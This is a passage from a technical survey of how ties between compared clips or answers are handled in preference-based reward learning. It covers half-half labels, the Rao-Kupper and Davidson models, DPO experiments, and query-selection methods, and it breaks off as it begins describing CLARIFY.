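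It is hard to say how much the lapse rate contributed. Christiano and colleagues (2017) reported that it helped in early experiments, but they never removed it in their published ablations, which change one part of the method at a time. Those ablations covered how they chose queries, the number of reward models, the timing of the labels, the penalty on large weights, the clip length and the type of feedback. The team also fixed the lapse rate at 10% for everyone, which assumes that people's error rate is constant.

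### The case for the half-half label

The rule's main advantage is simplicity. The same loss handles all the usable answers, with a tie labeled 0.5, and there is no extra parameter to estimate or tune. The rule is also symmetric, so swapping the two clips doesn't change a tie's label.

Statisticians and sports federations had long scored ties this way. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes it as straightforward to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) gives two common versions, one that credits each side with half a win and another that credits each with a full win. The second version doubles the tie loss, so a tie weighs as much as two ordinary comparisons. The 2017 label uses the first version, which gives every answer the same total weight.

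Chess ratings treat draws the same way. After each game, Elo's system changes a player's rating by $K(s-\hat P)$, where $s$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, explain that for games without draws this is the Bradley–Terry fit, updated one game at a time. The term in brackets is the negative of the clip loss's slope. A gap of 2 is about 350 rating points on the international chess federation's scale. With that gap and a $K$ of 20, the favourite gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a draw or 17.6 for a defeat. Drawing with a much weaker player counts as evidence that the two are closer than their ratings suggest, and the half-half label applies the same reasoning to clips.

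Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their simulated teacher's ties between scoreless Atari clips are informative "as long as they are not too common". Two clips of a game may look quite different, with the player on opposite sides of the screen and different enemies in view. A tie trains the reward model to ignore these differences. But if every label were a tie, a reward model that gave every step the same number would fit the data perfectly, and the agent would learn nothing from it. The reward model therefore also needs binary labels to learn which differences matter.

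The remark comes from a footnote that gives no measurement and no figure for "too common". It also concerns a teacher that reports a tie only when two clips' true totals are identical, so a target gap of exactly zero is correct. A person who presses the up arrow may have seen a small difference and thought it not worth mentioning. Lee and colleagues' simulated teacher imitates this by calling any gap below a threshold a tie, and on their hardest walking task its labels trained better agents than perfect labels did.

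### An answer the model cannot give

The Bradley–Terry model's win probabilities for the two clips add up to one, so a tie has zero probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which deals with training language models on comparisons of their answers, treats this as a known weakness. The model always makes the stronger of two items more likely to win. If they are equally strong, it gives each a 50% chance of winning and still no chance of a tie.

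For a binary label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the teacher's answer. The loss for a half-half label can't be read the same way, because that would give a tie a probability of $\sqrt{\hat P(1-\hat P)}$. For two equal clips that is 0.5, on top of 0.5 for each clip winning, so the three probabilities add up to 1.5. Szczecinski and Djebbi point out the same fault in a 1999 paper by Glickman on chess ratings, which used this square root for draws and left the chances of winning unchanged. They also see a logical gap in Elo's method, which counts draws but gives no way to calculate their probability.

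When a tie counts as half a win for each clip, a prediction of 0.5 could mean that the teacher will probably call the clips equal, or that the teacher will clearly prefer one but the reward model can't predict which. Researchers therefore can't use the reward model to estimate how many ties a batch of queries will produce, or check such an estimate against the actual number.

The loss also cannot distinguish agreement from disagreement, because ten people who all call a pair a tie produce the same total loss, at every reward gap, as ten who split five to five. The first group sees no difference between the clips, while the second may see an important one and disagree about its value. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of crowdsourced labels with four annotators watching the same pair of robot clips: one prefers the first, one prefers the second, one calls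 them equal and one gives no label. Under the half-half loss, the first three answers together count the same as three ties.

The 0.5 can be defended as the teacher's estimate of the probability that they would pick each clip if they had to choose. Under this reading, cross-entropy is a good measure of how far the reward model's prediction is from that estimate, and training works as intended. This justifies the procedure but not the usual interpretation of its results. A teacher who reported a probability of one half would provide much more information than a single comparison does, yet the loss gives both the same weight. If ties are instead ordinary answers, the half-half loss is the correct likelihood only for one special case of Davidson's three-answer model, in which evenly matched clips tie half the time. With other tie rates, the loss shrinks the fitted reward gaps.

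### The convention in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on clips still uses the half-half label, usually without discussing it. Gao and colleagues label indifference 0.5 and use the standard cross-entropy loss, but they weight each step by how closely it resembles an expert's demonstration. The weights within a clip add up to one, so a tie pulls together two weighted averages instead of two sums, and it affects the most expert-like steps most.

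Yuan and colleagues use labels of 0, 1 and 0.5, with 0.5 for a tie. For their walking and maze tasks, the labels come from a large crowd of human annotators. They replace the single reward model with a mixture of four, so that different components can learn different people's criteria, but keep the Bradley–Terry loss.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trains simulated robots for up to 100 imaginary users with different tastes in speed, height or energy use. Its main description of the labels mentions only 0 and 1. Ties appear in the appendix, which describes a noisy teacher modelled on Lee and colleagues' design. If two clips' total rewards differ by less than a tenth of that user's average total, the teacher labels the pair 0.5, and the same loss treats this as an evenly split target. The teacher then flips 10% of the remaining labels.

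Not every paper follows this convention. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines a label for equal preference, but its loss has terms only for the two strict preferences. The paper then rewrites the loss over pairs of a preferred and a rejected clip, which leaves no place for a tie. It labels a tie 0 and a win for the second clip −1. In *PrefO2O*, whose loss also ignores ties, 0 means that the second clip won and −1 means a tie. Training on the first paper's labels with *PrefO2O*'s loss would therefore count every tie as a win for the second clip and discard all of the second clip's real wins.

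## Modelling the tie as a third answer with its own probability

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a model that gives the tie its own probability, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Each adds a single parameter to the Bradley–Terry model, so that "first", "second" and "tie" have probabilities that add up to one. The loss for any label, including a tie, is then the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. The fitted model also predicts how many ties a batch of queries will produce, which researchers can check against the labels.

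### Rao and Kupper: a difference too small to notice

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may be unable to sense a small difference. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes their extra parameter as a judge's inability to tell two items apart.

Suppose the teacher senses the reward gap $\Delta$ with some random error, as $\Delta+\varepsilon$, and the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A teacher who chose the first clip whenever the sensed gap was above zero would do so with probability $F(\Delta)$, which is the Bradley–Terry rule. In Rao and Kupper's model, the teacher instead has a threshold $\alpha$, and prefers the first clip if the sensed gap is above $\alpha$, prefers the second if it is below $-\alpha$, and reports a tie if it lies in between.

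The error must exceed $\alpha-\Delta$ for the first clip to win, which happens with probability $F(\Delta-\alpha)$. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the three probabilities are

$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}},\qquad P_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{\Delta}},$$

$$P_{\text{tie}} = 1-P_{\text{first}}-P_{\text{second}} = (\theta^2-1)\,P_{\text{first}}\,P_{\text{second}}.$$

The last step puts all the terms over the denominator $(1+\theta e^{-\Delta})(1+\theta e^{\Delta})$, where everything in the numerator cancels except $\theta^2-1$.

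Two equal clips tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. At $\theta=1$ the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. At $\theta=3$ equal clips tie half the time, and the threshold is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A teacher with no threshold would pick the better of two clips whose scores differ by 1.10 three times in four.

Robotics researchers use the same model under another name. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let simulated users answer "About Equal" when a robot showed them two movements. They defined a minimum perceivable difference $\delta$ and set

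$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta-\Delta)},\qquad P_{\text{tie}} = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P_{\text{first}}\,P_{\text{second}}.$$

These are Rao and Kupper's formulas with $\theta=e^{\delta}$. In most of the simulations $\delta$ was 1, so movements with equal reward tied 46% of the time. The robot could also infer an unknown $\delta$ for each user along with the reward. People in the user study had to choose a side, so the "About Equal" results come from simulated users.

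Bıyık and colleagues took the idea from K. Krishnan, who worked on travel choices. His 1977 paper, *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, added the minimum perceivable difference to the two-way logistic model. He tested the new model on commuters' choices of how to get to the train from Lindenwold, New Jersey, to Philadelphia. For travellers whose data had not been used to fit it, it predicted choices significantly better than the original model.

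### Davidson: a tie that leaves the odds alone

Davidson started from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It implies that the odds between two items depend only on their own strengths, whatever other options are available. For two clips, giving the teacher a tie key must therefore leave the odds of "first" against "second" at $e^{\Delta}$ to 1, as in Bradley–Terry.

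Davidson kept those odds and added one requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P_{\text{first}} = e^{\Delta}P_{\text{second}},\qquad P_{\text{tie}} = 2\nu\sqrt{P_{\text{first}}P_{\text{second}}}.$$

Since the three must add up to one, $P_{\text{second}}\,(1+e^{\Delta}+2\nu e^{\Delta/2}) = 1$. Dividing through by $e^{\Delta/2}$ gives a symmetrical form:

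$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{Z},\quad P_{\text{second}} = \frac{e^{-\Delta/2}}{Z},\quad P_{\text{tie}} = \frac{2\nu}{Z},\qquad Z = e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu.$$

Equal clips tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$, so $\nu=1$ makes them tie half the time and $\nu=0$ restores Bradley–Terry.

The table compares the two models when both give equal clips a 50% chance of a tie.

| Reward gap Δ | Rao–Kupper: first / tie / second | Davidson: first / tie / second |
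|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 |

At a gap of 4, a teacher following Davidson's model still labels one pair in five a tie, although it is 55 times as likely to answer "first" as "second". A teacher following Rao and Kupper's model labels one pair in twenty a tie. If people hardly ever tie clips that are plainly different, the Rao–Kupper model will describe their labels better.

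The models also differ in which answers the tie key replaces. At a gap of 1, a teacher with only two keys picks the better clip 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. In Davidson's model, adding a tie key replaces 47% of both the right and the wrong answers. In Rao and Kupper's, it replaces 35% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones, so the odds of a right answer among those that remain rise from 2.7 to 1 to 4.4 to 1. This change in odds violates Luce's axiom, but it seems plausible for people watching clips, since someone about to make a mistake has usually sensed only a small difference. A researcher could test this by giving the same queries to people with and without the tie key.

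### How both models relate to the half-half label

Taking minus the logarithm of each tie probability gives the two tie losses:

$$L_{\text{Davidson}} = -\tfrac12\log P_{\text{first}} - \tfrac12\log P_{\text{second}} - \log 2\nu,$$

$$L_{\text{Rao–Kupper}} = -\log P_{\text{first}} - \log P_{\text{second}} - \log(\theta^2-1).$$

The last term in each does not involve $\Delta$, so it has no effect on the rewards when the tie parameter is fixed. A tie therefore counts as half a win for each clip in Davidson's model and as a full win for each in Rao and Kupper's.

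As $\nu$ goes to 0 in Davidson's model and $\theta$ goes to 1 in Rao and Kupper's, the win probabilities approach the Bradley–Terry probabilities $\hat P$ and $1-\hat P$. Up to a constant, Davidson's tie loss becomes the half-half loss, $\log(2\cosh(\Delta/2))$, and Rao and Kupper's becomes twice that. The constants grow without limit because the probability of a tie goes to 0, but they don't depend on $\Delta$, so they don't affect the gradient with respect to it.

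The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap determines how strongly a tie pulls the two clips' rewards together. For a Rao–Kupper tie the slope is $P_{\text{first}}-P_{\text{second}}$, and for a Davidson tie it is half that difference. If clips with equal rewards tie half the time, a tie at a reward gap of 2 has a slope of 0.67 under Rao–Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson, compared with 0.38 for the half-half label.

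The half-half loss treats ten people who all call a pair a tie the same as ten who split five to five, and so does Davidson's model when it sets the rewards with $\nu$ fixed. This is because the fitted strengths in Davidson's model depend on the answers only through each item's wins plus half its ties, while the total number of ties determines the tie parameter. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists this among the model's known properties. In the Rao–Kupper model, ten ties pull the two rewards together twice as hard as a five-five split at the same reward gap, so unanimous indifference is stronger evidence of equality than disagreement is.

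The same property means that if every item is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them exactly as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie would, whatever the value of $\nu$. Firth and colleagues extend this result to comparisons among more than two items. Clips are almost never compared in such a balanced way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, but it suggests that the choice of tie model affects the size of the gaps between clips more than their order.

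For one value of the parameter, Davidson's model and the half-half label agree completely. When $\nu=1$, the denominator $Z$ is a perfect square, and with $p=F(\Delta/2)$ the three probabilities are

$$P_{\text{first}} = p^2,\qquad P_{\text{tie}} = 2p(1-p),\qquad P_{\text{second}} = (1-p)^2.$$

When its tie parameter is $\nu = 2$, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as a teacher who casts two independent Bradley–Terry votes, each at half the true gap $\Delta$, and reports a tie when the votes split. Its loss is then exactly twice the half-half loss at a gap of $\Delta/2$, apart from a constant for each tie. Training with half-half labels would therefore find the same rewards as Davidson's model, but scaled down by half.

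### How much the half-half label shrinks the gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the shrinkage for the case in which people answer by the Rao–Kupper model. Suppose that ties are split evenly between the clips, by half-half labels or by coin tosses, and that a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to unlimited data. The fitted probability is then $\hat P = P_{\text{first}}+\tfrac12P_{\text{tie}}$. At a true gap of 1 with $\theta=3$, this is $0.475+0.208=0.683$, and the Bradley–Terry gap for a probability of 0.683 is 0.77. In general, the learned gap is

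$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

| True gap | Learned gap if people answer by Rao–Kupper (θ = 3) | Learned gap if people answer by Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 2.00 |

The learned gap always has the same sign as the true one, so the better clip still scores higher. Under Rao–Kupper the gap shrinks by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 for $\theta=2$, 0.51 for $\theta=3$ and 0.96 for $\theta=5$. Liu and colleagues argue that this shrinkage is large enough to matter, citing earlier work in which ten reward models trained on a well-known set of chatbot comparisons gave 83.6% of the pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94.

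This shrinkage often matters less for an agent trained on the rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant standard deviation, which cancels any shrinkage that is proportionally the same at every gap, as it is for Davidson's model with $\nu=1$. Under Rao–Kupper with $\theta=3$, tiny gaps shrink by a quarter and very large ones by almost nothing in proportion, so even after rescaling the agent would earn somewhat too little for small improvements compared with large ones. The learned gaps are also slightly inconsistent. If three clips have true totals of 0, 1 and 2, the half-half labels imply gaps of 0.77, 0.77 and 1.61, but the first two sum to 1.54, so no three totals satisfy all of them.

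Uneven tie rates are a more serious problem. If people readily call two fallen robots equal but notice small differences between walking ones, half-half labels shrink the reward gaps among fallen robots more than those among walking robots, and no single rescaling can restore both. The absolute size of the gaps also matters when someone adds the learned reward to a fixed penalty, such as one for large torques, or uses it to predict how often people will agree.

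When people have no tie key, whether the gaps shrink depends on how they choose when they see a tie. Liu and colleagues assume that they pick at random. In Rao and Kupper's model, however, the judge still senses a small difference below the threshold. If a judge forced to choose goes by that difference, the answers follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly and the gaps do not shrink. When ties are recorded and labelled half-half, the gaps shrink under either assumption.

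### The 2024 experiments on language models

Two groups tested three-answer models in 2024 by training language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The reward gap between any two such answers is therefore zero at the start of training. Both experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and other programs supplied the ties.

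In the first of three tests, Liu and colleagues drew a random reward function, generated answers from the Rao–Kupper model and trained two copies of the same network. One used the Rao–Kupper loss, and the other used Bradley–Terry with every tie turned into a random preference. The Bradley–Terry copy's gaps were further from the truth by 0.021 at $\theta=2$, 0.024 at $\theta=5$ and 0.035 at $\theta=10$. The direction fits the theory, but the differences are much smaller than the theoretical limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62, and the simulated answers came from the same model being tested.

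The second test tried to correct the gaps for shrinkage in training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. This dataset has more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and no ties. With ordinary DPO, a model with 160 million parameters picked the preferred answer 53.3% of the time. With the correction, it reached 55.8% at $\theta=2$, 60.4% at $\theta=5$ and 59.6% at $\theta=10$. A model with 2.8 billion parameters was then trained with the correction at $\theta=5$. Its answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons when the language model Llama 3 was the judge, and in 53.7% when Qwen2 was.

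However, the published correction works in the wrong direction. It treats the current gap as already shrunken, solves for the larger gap that would have produced it and puts that larger gap into the Bradley–Terry loss. Training stops when the larger gap matches the labels, which are themselves shrunken. With $\theta=3$ and a true gap of 1, the larger gap settles at 0.77 and the model's own gap at 0.58. Undoing the shrinkage would mean applying the shrinkage formula to the model's gap before comparing it with the labels. Unless the code differs from the printed steps, something other than recovering the true gaps raised the accuracy.

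For the third test, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label which pairs in HH-RLHF had equally good answers. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553. Because there were so few ties, the team built smaller training sets with different shares of them, then compared ordinary DPO with a version using the Rao–Kupper loss at $\theta=5$. One language model labelled the ties and the other judged the results. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties grew, and won significantly more than half the time when every pair was a tie.

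That last result is weak evidence about learning from ties. The tie loss has zero slope when the gap is zero, and DPO usually starts the model as a copy of its reference, which makes every gap zero. Trained on ties alone, a tie-aware model would therefore not change at all. The ordinary model learned to prefer one of two equally good answers in every pair. The win rate thus compares a model trained on arbitrary preferences with one that was hardly trained.

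The other group, at Cambridge, built both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They set $\theta=3$ and $\nu=1$ without tuning, assuming that equally good answers tie half the time. They tested on translating Chinese and French into English and on summarizing Reddit posts.

For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and the team scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations made a "clear" pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair, so half the training pairs were ties. For summaries, the team trained a model by ordinary DPO on all the human comparisons, then labelled each post's pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

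The table gives each method's best score over the values of $\beta$ that the team tried. The summary score is how often a reward model called PairRM ranked the output above a human-written summary.

| Training | Chinese–English (BLEURT) | French–English (BLEURT) | Summaries (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 76.5 | 71.5% |
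| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 76.4 | 69.5% |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 68.0% |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 71.5% |

The Chinese row for clear pairs leaves out one run that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times too long. The best scores are close, and with only 256 test summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three points. The methods differ more when the trained model stays near its starting point. On Chinese, the tie-aware models reached 67.1 after moving less than half as far from the starting model as ordinary DPO needed. On summaries at $\beta=0.3$, ordinary DPO won 63.7% with clear pairs only and 58.6% with ties added, while the tie-aware models won 68.0% and 68.8%.

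The French results are less favourable than the team's summary of them. Several Rao–Kupper runs produced translations that were 20% to 57% too long. On COMET, a second quality measure, the best tie-aware models scored 86.1 and 86.3, while ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs scored 86.5.

The tie-aware models were better at recognising ties. On 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs held out of training, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties when the Rao–Kupper rule was applied to its reward gaps. The model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. Ordinary DPO had given many tied translations large gaps in one direction or the other, with a standard deviation of 13, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper model.

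Ordinary DPO in these tests never used the half-half label. For each tied pair of translations, the team marked the version with the slightly higher score as the winner. Reversing the winners of the tied summaries gave much the same result (60.9% instead of 58.6%), which supports treating those pairs as ties. The experiment gives good reason not to invent a winner for a tie, but it does not compare the three-answer models with models trained on the half-half label.

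### Ties from people

The statistical models were first applied to ties in human judgments. Agresti (1992) notes that Rao and Kupper, Davidson, and the earlier pair Glenn and David all illustrated their methods with the same 1958 experiment on 30 secretaries. In survey research, the model in *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* lets the threshold vary between people and with the conditions of the choice. Tests of the model on synthetic and real answers showed that ignoring thresholds can lead to errors in estimation and prediction.

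People declare ties more often when the options are closely matched, roughly as both models predict. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs of language models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. If 21.1% is the chance of a tie at equality, then $\theta$ is about 1.5, and half-half labels would shrink a true gap of 1 only to 0.96. This estimate is rough, because two language models can be equally good overall and still give very different answers to one question. Still, 21.1% is far below the 50% that the Cambridge team assumed and the 67% implied by the $\theta=5$ that Liu and colleagues used.

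The evidence closest to clips of an agent comes from video generation, where annotators also compare two short videos. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) used the Rao–Kupper model on comparisons that included ties. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable reward gaps, as if annotators had clearly preferred one video. The Rao–Kupper model kept the gaps for tied pairs near zero and the gaps between clearly different videos large. Gaps between tied videos are a problem when a generator trains on the reward, because training will optimize it for differences that people could not see.

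*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Rao–Kupper loss. Five professional annotators compared 30,000 pairs of videos from the generator the team wanted to improve, and the team added pairs from other sources, including real videos matched against generated ones. The loss kept widening the score gaps on these easy pairs, and the reward model began to rely on superficial signs that a video was synthetic. The team therefore stopped an easy pair's gap from contributing once it exceeded the average gap on the harder pairs. The loss as written has terms only for preferred and rejected videos, so it is hard to credit the ties with any of the reward model's 11% to 15% gain in accuracy over earlier ones.

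Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, used the half-half label for ties instead. Their annotators passed or failed one video at a time, on questions such as whether the subject's body looked deformed. They then paired the videos, counting a pass as better than a fail and two passes as a tie. They left out pairs of fails, because one failed video can be much worse than another. Without the ties, the reward model can score one acceptable video far above another because of some accidental feature, which the generator then learns to reproduce.

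*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* kept every tie. Lian and colleagues argue that doing the same with their own pass-or-fail labels would add false ties between failed videos and make the reward model worse at telling videos apart. This objection is about which pairs should be labelled ties, so it doesn't settle whether the half-half loss or the Rao–Kupper loss would do better on the same ties.

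## Leaving ties out

The half-half label and the three-answer models both use a tie as evidence about the reward, but many teams consider it a wasted query. They think a near-tie takes up a person's time and yields mostly noise, because the difference between the clips is too small to see. Some of these teams give the teacher no tie key. Others discard ties before training or write software that avoids showing close pairs.

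### Forced choice

A forced choice is a query with no tie option. Its appeal is that every answer gives a binary label that the Bradley–Terry loss can use directly. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots this way in *S-EPOA*. Their simulated teacher compares the true totals of the whole runs that the two clips came from. If the totals differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average, it picks a clip at random, as the team expects a person would when they can't see a difference.

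Leaving out the tie option turns some ties into wrong labels. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on how robots learn from people, simulated users who could answer "About Equal" consistently gave fewer wrong answers than users who had to pick a side. This result comes partly from how the users were simulated, because they are most likely to make mistakes on the close pairs they would otherwise call equal.

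### Clear preferences only

Meta's work on its Llama chatbots shows why language-model developers began to filter comparisons. Annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) rated how much better the preferred answer was, on four levels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward models were less accurate when the two answers were more alike, and annotators agreed with each other less often. The paper argued that accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving the chatbot.

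*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team filtered out samples with similar responses before training the reward model. The team also avoided ties between two bad answers when annotators compared messages in which the chatbot used tools such as a search engine. If both messages had major problems, annotators edited one instead of choosing.

The filtering continues in newer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by three to five people. Annotators could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they could not call the answers equal. The team coded the preferences as 1, 2 or 3, with a sign showing which answer was preferred. For each pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed best, removed the pair if those scores differed by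 more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the public dataset, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

Under these rules, a pair's average rounds to zero only when people who each saw a slight difference split two to one, so a zero doesn't mean that anyone saw a tie. For example, scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to zero. The team would already have removed any pair with scores of 2 and −1, because they are three points apart. Dropping the pairs that round to zero therefore also drops the majority's opinion.

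The number of ties depends on who labels the pairs. Scores from the company that supplied the multilingual annotators clustered near zero, while those from the company that supplied the other annotators clustered near "better" for one side or the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second company trained its annotators to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual questions were easier.

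### Machine labellers that rarely call a tie

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, also discard a vision-language model's "no preference" answers, as *RL-VLM-F* and Müller and Kudenko do. They do this in their pairwise tests, in which GPT-5.6 Luna compares images of a robot arm. Their main method asks the model to rank three to five images at once and accepts only a complete ranking, so there can be no ties. Splitting a ranking of five images into pairs gives ten preferences, even if some of the images look the same.

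Discarding "no preference" answers does little if the labeller hardly ever gives them. Müller and Kudenko measured how often a small vision-language model gave such answers, using 100 images from each of seven simulated robot tasks. The model compared every image with itself and with every other image in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task.

| Task | Model | "No preference" answers | Accuracy of the other answers |
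|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 613 | 75.3% |
| Stove burner | Qwen3-VL | 563 | 70.2% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL | 707 | 60.4% |

Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. On the button and window tasks, Ovis2 picked a winner even when the two images were identical. It also chose the second image in at least 80% of the comparisons on each of its four tasks. When software shows images in random order, an answer that depends only on their order is equally likely to favor either image, which makes it a noisier version of the half-half label.

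Müller and Kudenko suggest that fewer "no preference" answers could indicate better labels. Ovis2's results fit this, but Qwen3-VL gave more of these answers on its most accurate task than on its second most accurate one.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, also note that vision-language models rarely choose "Can't decide". They used GPT-5 to compare videos of a four-legged robot, and their prompt told it when to give that answer. GPT-5 had to estimate the robot's height and tilt in three frames of each video, run a statistical test on the estimates, and answer "Can't decide" if neither measure differed significantly. When pairs were chosen in an ordinary way, GPT-5 left 46.9% of them undecided, and only 61.9% of its other answers were correct. A test on three frames can detect only large differences, so one video may have been better in some of the undecided pairs.

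### Software that avoids close pairs

Many systems train several reward models on the same labels, then query the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. Mu and colleagues gave an approximate proof that this favours near-ties. Suppose each reward model estimates a clip's total reward with a random error of the same typical size. If the true gap between two clips is zero, some models favour one clip and some the other. If the gap is large, nearly all of them give the better clip a probability close to 1, so their predictions hardly vary. With errors of standard deviation 1, the proof's formula gives a variance in predicted probability of 0.063 at a gap of 0, 0.038 at a gap of 2 and 0.011 at a gap of 4. In practice, reward models probably make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, so disagreement can also pick out pairs whose clips differ a lot.

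*S-EPOA* tries to create pairs that people can tell apart. Before anyone labels anything, the agent practises many "skills", which are different settings of a single policy. It earns a reward for reaching states that are likely under its current skill but rare overall, so the skills come to look different from one another. A separate network learns to predict how much learned reward each skill collects. The software then gives each candidate pair a score,

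$$\text{score} = (1+D)(1+V),$$

where $D$ is the predicted difference between the two clips' skills and $V$ is the disagreement among the reward models, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It queries the pairs with the highest scores. A pair with $D=1$ and $V=0$ scores 2, while a pair with 0.5 on both scores 2.25, so the rule prefers a mixture.

The simulated teacher could tell apart 48% of the pairs chosen this way for a running cheetah robot, compared with 33% of the pairs chosen by disagreement alone. For a running two-legged robot the figures were 46% and 24%, but for two four-legged tasks the gain was only two or three percentage points. The agents also learned faster when the teacher never made mistakes, so avoiding near-ties explains only part of the benefit, and varied behaviour itself seems to help. But $D$ comes from the learned reward, so if the reward model wrongly rates two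 skills as equal, the software may pass over a pair that people would find easy to compare.

Ni and colleagues instead look for pairs that clearly differ in how the robot moves.

Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the near-ties to the agent, which produces similar clips when it keeps adjusting one policy. Their system therefore trains a new policy from scratch each time the reward model changes, and the teacher compares its behaviour with that of an earlier policy. The reward model learns only from pairs with a winner. The undecided pairs help train a second network, the discriminator, which predicts whether a person could tell two policies apart. Each new policy is rewarded both for scoring well with the reward model and for being easy to distinguish from earlier policies, with 60% of the weight on distinguishability.

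The team tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn a target height and tilt. They varied the smallest difference the simulated teacher could notice. At the coarsest of three settings, which they chose after testing five people, DAPPER needed the fewest queries. A version without the distinguishability reward needed over three times as many, and the ordinary method, which compares clips from one policy, failed to learn within 2,000 queries. With GPT-5 as the labeller, DAPPER cut the share of comparisons GPT-5 left undecided from 46.9% to 23.6% and raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 84.7%.

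DAPPER also beat the ordinary method when the teacher could notice even the smallest difference, so varied behaviour again explains part of the gain. DAPPER uses more computing to reduce labelling. Training a new policy took 12 to 13 minutes per round, while a person would need about 70 seconds to answer the ten queries. Even so, DAPPER finished in about half the time of the fastest version of the ordinary method.

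DAPPER can also favor earlier policies that the discriminator rates as easy to distinguish from the new one. When it favored them strongly, the same easy comparisons dominated and the reward model learned less from each query. In the setting DAPPER adopted, the easiest earlier policy is only about 0.1% more likely to be picked than the hardest, so the choice is effectively random.

### How CLARIFY finds pairs that people can tell apart

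Ni Mu, who co-led *S-EPOA*, also led Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, which handles agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The teacher either prefers a clip or skips the pair because the clips are too similar. As in DAPPER, the reward model never trains on the skipped pairs, but the software uses them to learn which pairs to avoid. It works as follows:
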